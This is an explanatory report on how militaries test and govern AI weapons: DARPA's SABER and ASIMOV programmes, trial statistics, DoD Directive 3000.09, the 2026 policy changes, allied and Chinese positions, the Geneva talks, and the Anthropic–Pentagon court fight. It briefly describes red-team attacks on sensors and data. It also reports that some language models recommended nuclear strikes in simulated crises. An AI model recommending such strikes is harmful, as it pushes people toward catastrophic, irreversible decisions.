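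DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack complete military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and have access to the AI's inner workings. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the security risks of AI-enabled systems on the battlefield remain "largely unknown".

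SABER will test ground vehicles first and drones afterwards. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work focused too much on the model. An attacker can also alter the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the communications links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the attackers will receive different amounts of information about each system and will have to consider several sensors. A patch that fools a vehicle's camera may not fool its lidar, which measures distance with a laser.

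Kitware, one of the contractors, has a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks, and it also builds machines for In the Moment. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so its final results can't appear before the middle of 2027.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Fifty unsuccessful attacks are much weaker evidence that there is none. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the success rate, but only for further attacks of the same kind by the same sort of team, not for an enemy who tries something new.

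### Putting a number on ethics

Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), deals with failures that have no agreed measure. It aims to build benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to do that task in line with military values. The contractors, named in late 2024, are to build software that generates many versions of a scenario and makes them gradually harder.

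A scenario might begin with a drone watching an armed vehicle on an empty road. Later versions could add a bus, then poor visibility, then an order that leaves it unclear whether the drone may wait. If five features each have four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, more than a panel of officers is likely to write by hand. Testers could look for the level at which a system's choices become unacceptable.

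Somebody still has to decide which actions are acceptable in each scenario. Law and doctrine may settle the easy cases, but experts may disagree about the hard ones, as the In the Moment medics did, and a single score would not reflect that disagreement. The generated scenarios also may not match the mix of cases in a war, so a system that fails in 1 per cent of them could fail more or less often in use. Such a benchmark may be most useful for setting limits, for example by showing that a drone handles empty roads well but shouldn't operate near traffic.

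### Who has the capacity to test

Tests of this kind need aircraft, ranges and people, and demand for the X-62A already exceeds supply. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), reports that organisers sought three research projects for its flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals. After an upgrade, the aircraft is due to work with VENOM, a group of F-16s in Florida that the Air Force has converted to test autonomy.

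The Pentagon has also cut its independent oversight of weapons testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, reviews the services' test plans and reports on whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He cited a review that found redundant functions, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

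The services run most of the tests themselves, so this cut does not necessarily reduce the number of flights. It does reduce the number of people who can question a test plan without having a stake in the system. That is a serious loss for learned systems, because the value of their test results depends heavily on whether the trials were independent, which version flew, and who chose the conditions. SIGNAL Media lists the same office among SABER's partners, so its smaller staff must also learn new kinds of tests.

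Testers also have less time than before. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, new commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release. In that time, a team could run thousands of automated trials on a language model but could hardly run 300 exercises with a real staff.

### From test results to a claim

An assurance argument breaks a claim about a system into parts, gives the evidence for each part, and states the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, engineers can test each part of the claim "Version 12 may fly practice intercepts over this range by day, with a safety pilot aboard."

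Testing the parts of a claim separately can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose 300 flights show that a learned controller issues commands that would cross an altitude limit in at most 1 per cent of flights, and 300 provoked attempts show that the monitor fails to stop at most 1 per cent. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft will cross the limit in at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 flights. Showing this by flying the complete system would take about 30,000 flights. The combined result is less certain, because two bounds that each have 95 per cent confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90 per cent confidence. The reduction in trials is also lost if one faulty altimeter can make both the controller and the monitor fail, because their failures are then not independent.

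| Claim | What can support it | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays above a set altitude | A proof for a model of the aircraft, and flights that try to break the limit | A faulty altimeter, or flight outside the model's conditions |
| It fails in at most 1% of intercepts like those in the test | About 300 independent trials without a failure | Retraining, new settings or a new sensor |
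| It withstands certain known attacks | Repeated attempts by a skilled red team | A new attack |
| It will attack only enemy aircraft in a future war | Partial evidence from trials with known aircraft | An unfamiliar aircraft, or an enemy who imitates a friendly one |

A commander choosing between the machine and a pilot also needs to know whether the machine would make fewer errors. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases and pilots in 2 per cent, showing the difference would take about 2,300 trials of each, by the formula from the bridge example. The trials would also have to include aircraft that neither the machine nor the pilots had been told to expect.

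## Rules on who may give a machine decision power

Someone with authority has to judge whether the evidence from a machine's trials is good enough to justify using it in war. For American weapons, the main rule on who makes that judgment is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is Pentagon policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

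The directive sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets, and it exempts several kinds of weapon from that approval. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack, although many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of one model. A loitering munition that an officer sends against one column on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, even if software steers the final dive. If the officer instead sets the same munition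 to destroy any T-72 tank it finds within ten kilometres, the munition is autonomous. A weapon that can select targets without a person is still autonomous when someone watches it and can stop it.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless their intended use falls under an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | The munition sent against one column |
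| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects | A Phalanx gun firing at missiles |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

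None of the exemptions lets an autonomous weapon choose people as targets. A sentry gun that did so would need senior approval.

A Patriot battery that defends a base in automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption. The Patriot accidents of 2003, which happened before the Pentagon had any such directive, are a reason not to treat exempt weapons as low-risk. The exemption is still defensible, because waiting for a person is most dangerous in defence against massed missiles. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and their programmes have to document why they are exempt.

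The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, or systems that aren't weapons. This leaves out planning software, triage assistants and software that defends computer networks. It probably also leaves out a stand-alone program that lists targets for officers to approve, although such a program may have more influence on who dies than a missile's guidance system does.

### The two reviews

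The tank-hunting munition would go through two reviews. The first comes before formal development, which usually begins after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. It requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second comes before fielding and requires approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

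| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the system, its controls and the training show that they can |
| Limits | The weapon is designed to finish within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask | No separate item, but a general rule of the directive still applies |
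| Risk to others | The design and the plan for its use account for people and things that aren't targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards exist, and somebody monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance and reliability, including against enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
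| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | The intended use follows them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the Pentagon calls the project. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war, but not if the unit uses it only in an exercise.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the standard must fit the harm an unintended attack could do. The Pentagon doesn't have to achieve the lowest possible risk either, since the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, because a jammer and a bomb do different amounts of harm. But two groups of officials could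 look at the same 300 trials of a munition without a failure, which support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, and reach opposite decisions. At a rate of 1 per cent, firing 2,000 of them would mean 20 failures. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could narrow officials' discretion.

The weapon also needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. It is hard to judge whether a change to a learned system is substantial, because retraining the munition on pictures of snow may change how it responds to any image while its design and purpose stay the same. The directive requires tests after each change to check that critical safety features still work. A working group of officials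 can advise on whether a changed weapon needs a new review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell how strict the officials have been.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

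The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify which level is appropriate for which weapon.

A commander can exercise judgement before launch. Suppose a commander using the tank-hunting munition knows that civilians have left the area, decides that an attack is justified, and limits the munition to one valley for twenty minutes. The reviewers could accept this as enough human judgement, even though nobody approves the specific tank it attacks. For a weapon meant for use in a town, they could require an operator to confirm each target.

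The definitions also show that the directive does not require approval of every attack. A weapon that always needs such approval is semi-autonomous, so if the directive required it, the senior officials would have no autonomous weapons to review.

The demand still includes some specific requirements. Controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the machine will do by itself. Operators need training, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The rules on controls and training are meant to prevent misunderstandings like the one behind the second Patriot accident in 2003.

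For systems that use AI, the directive adopts the Pentagon's principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't require an operator to be able to reach the weapon at every moment, and it doesn't explain how the principle applies to a munition whose radio link the enemy has jammed.

Officials have added to the confusion about humans in the loop. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement describes the department's practice, which could change without breaking the directive. The statement also does not specify which decisions are critical.

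### What changed in 2026

The official was responding to a Bloomberg report, reprinted by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, on the doctrine American forces use to choose targets. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but only the 2018 edition is available to the public, so Bloomberg's account is the main evidence of what the new one contains.

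The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a change from systems in which people initiate actions (in the loop) to ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them (on the loop). The doctrine adds that fast wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast, and it doesn't approve any weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also says commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. Still, the chapter tells officers and suppliers what direction the Pentagon expects to take.

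On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. By early December, no replacement for Directive 3000.09 had become public, and the 2023 text appeared to still be in force. Extending the directive's exemption for defending bases to any supervised weapon that attacks objects would be a small change, but the tank-hunting munition would then no longer need senior approval, provided that an operator could stop it.

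Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. His memo of late September allowed interim approvals, and he issued a corrected version on 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force.

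Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they defend bases and fire at objects. The memo therefore puts pressure mainly on ordinary approvals. Recording the harm from delay is sensible, since a drone may hit a base while officials wait for another test. But an official who wants two more weeks of trials should also be able to record what they might reveal, such as a tendency to fire at friendly aircraft. If the records list only the harm from waiting, approval will usually look safer.

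The corrected copy also changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel. They now go through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel, and the task force's work depends on getting weapons into use. Hegseth also deleted a sentence that would have had the deputy help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain these changes.

The largest planned change is Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. An internal memo of 30 November, reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets these dates:

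| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment and to act like a military service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach an initial ability to operate |

A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Directive 3000.09 covers every part of the Pentagon, so it would apply to the command. But it assigns the design and testing of weapons mainly to the military departments and to Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If the new command also buys weapons, an updated directive should say who tests them. Otherwise the organisation responsible for spreading autonomous weapons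 quickly could also produce most of the evidence that they work.

### Britain, NATO and China

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence, including planning tools that would fall outside the American directive. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks from design onwards. Projects with greater risks need approval from more senior people. The wider scope covers advisory software, which can shape a decision without being part of a weapon, but it also gives officials far more systems to examine.

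Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. It promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to the government, this could mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. The promise is closer to the American wording than it first sounds, because the tank-hunting munition in the valley might satisfy both.

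NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles help allies agree on what to expect of a shared system, but NATO leaves each member to apply them to its own weapons.

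China has told the UN that it supports banning unacceptable autonomous weapons. It describes these as weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a weapon with an off switch would fall outside it. China says that acceptable weapons must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. On paper, the suspension requirement is stricter than the American directive. China hasn't published a procedure like the two American reviews, so outsiders can't judge how its army applies the requirement.

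### Legal reviews and the talks in Geneva

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but its own policy requires legal reviews, a requirement restated in Directive 3000.09.

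In such a review, lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They can answer mostly from the design if the weapon is a rifle, but if it uses machine learning, the answer depends on how it performs in particular conditions. A munition that can distinguish tanks from tractors in a desert but not in snow might be lawful in one campaign and unlawful in another. The lawyers therefore need the test results, and should state the conditions in which their conclusion holds.

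The treaty doesn't prescribe a method for reviews or require states to publish them, and few states are known to carry them out regularly. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, but it is debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty in addition to these reviews. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict all others, for example by limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of use. Militaries could probably keep using the Phalanx against missiles. The tank-hunting munition would face restrictions, and the sentry gun that selects people would be illegal, whereas Directive 3000.09 would let senior officials approve it.

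In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to negotiate such a treaty. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

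The compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a treaty is still possible. The Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity, pointing out that in October 163 states had backed a UN resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument.

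Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, the states now have a mandate to draft a text. But an agreement that needs the consent of the countries most likely to use these weapons may prohibit only what those countries don't want. States that favour stricter rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, though the major military powers could stay out of it.

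### Nuclear decisions

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress also declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

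The 2022 statement covers more than the one by Biden and Xi because it includes actions that inform a decision, such as warning of an attack. Neither statement bars machines from helping with those actions. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still base it on a false warning from a classifier or on advice from a language model. Some language models readily recommended nuclear strikes in simulated crises. The statements are also political promises, and other countries cannot check whether the software in a command centre complies with them.

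### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges reliability

Official rules are written on the assumption that the armed forces decide whether a machine is reliable enough. In 2026, an AI company and the Pentagon went to court after the company kept part of that decision for itself.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic did not agree.

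Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. His position is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which officials may let a machine make that decision.

The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). It objects that a supplier shouldn't be able to withhold functions that the contract and the law allow. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product on which missions depend. If the software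 won't perform a lawful task during an operation, the commander may have no time to replace it.

Besides ending the contract, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates these measures to 27 February and 3 March and calls the record the government used to justify them "slim".

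Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called her decision a disgrace and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

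The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The final rulings also differed. On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith doesn't fit that description. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

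On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but decided that its motives didn't matter under this law. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as limited to hostile or deceptive acts, and warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

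Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

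The courts have ruled on what the government may do to a supplier, but not on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic cites the model's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, while two judges at a hearing in May treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the product. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," said Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. His opinion concluded that the defense secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

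There are good reasons to leave that judgement to the military. It knows the mission and the consequences of delay, and it can test the complete weapon against a realistic enemy. Unlike a company, it also answers to elected leaders. But the supplier knows more about how it trained the model and where the model has failed for other customers. The Pentagon wants weapons quickly, so it could be too easily satisfied, while a company worried about its reputation could be too cautious. A supplier's refusal is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a weapon is unsafe.

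The appeals court's reasoning also affects how suppliers repair their products. The court counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates as a way of influencing the model, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the version already deployed. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. The two positions are compatible if the military decides when to install each update, but it would then have to test the updates itself.

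Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often a weapon that used Claude would attack the wrong target. Independent testers could estimate that rate, and both sides might accept the estimate. They could still disagree about whether one wrong attack in a thousand is acceptable, and testing can't answer that question.

### Who checks

The American, British and NATO rules have much in common. They differ mainly in who checks compliance, which is nearly always the government that wants the weapon. The Pentagon's most independent check on testing is the operational test office, whose staff Hegseth cut in 2025. The Chinese entries in the table are the conditions that China told the UN acceptable weapons must meet.

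| Requirement | Rules that impose it | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated performance | Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests. JSP 936 and NATO's principles require reliability. | Three senior US officials review non-exempt autonomous weapons, and the test office examines programmes under its oversight. British officials review their own projects, and NATO members check themselves. |
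| Legal review | Article 36 binds parties to the protocol. Directive 3000.09 requires a review in the United States. | Government lawyers carry out the review, with no duty to publish it. |
| Human judgement | Directive 3000.09 asks for "appropriate levels". Britain promises "context-appropriate" involvement, and China asks for human control. Separate political statements cover nuclear decisions. | US officials look at controls, training and demonstrations. The statements on nuclear decisions have no inspection system. |
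| Traceability | Directive 3000.09 adopts the Pentagon's AI principles, which require methods and data that staff can audit. NATO has a similar principle, and JSP 936 requires that the relevant people understand the system. | Project staff keep the records, and officials inside the same government can examine them. |
| Ability to switch off | Directive 3000.09 requires procedures for deactivation. NATO's principle of governability and China's position also call for a way to stop the system. | US officials review the controls before fielding. NATO members and China check their own systems. |
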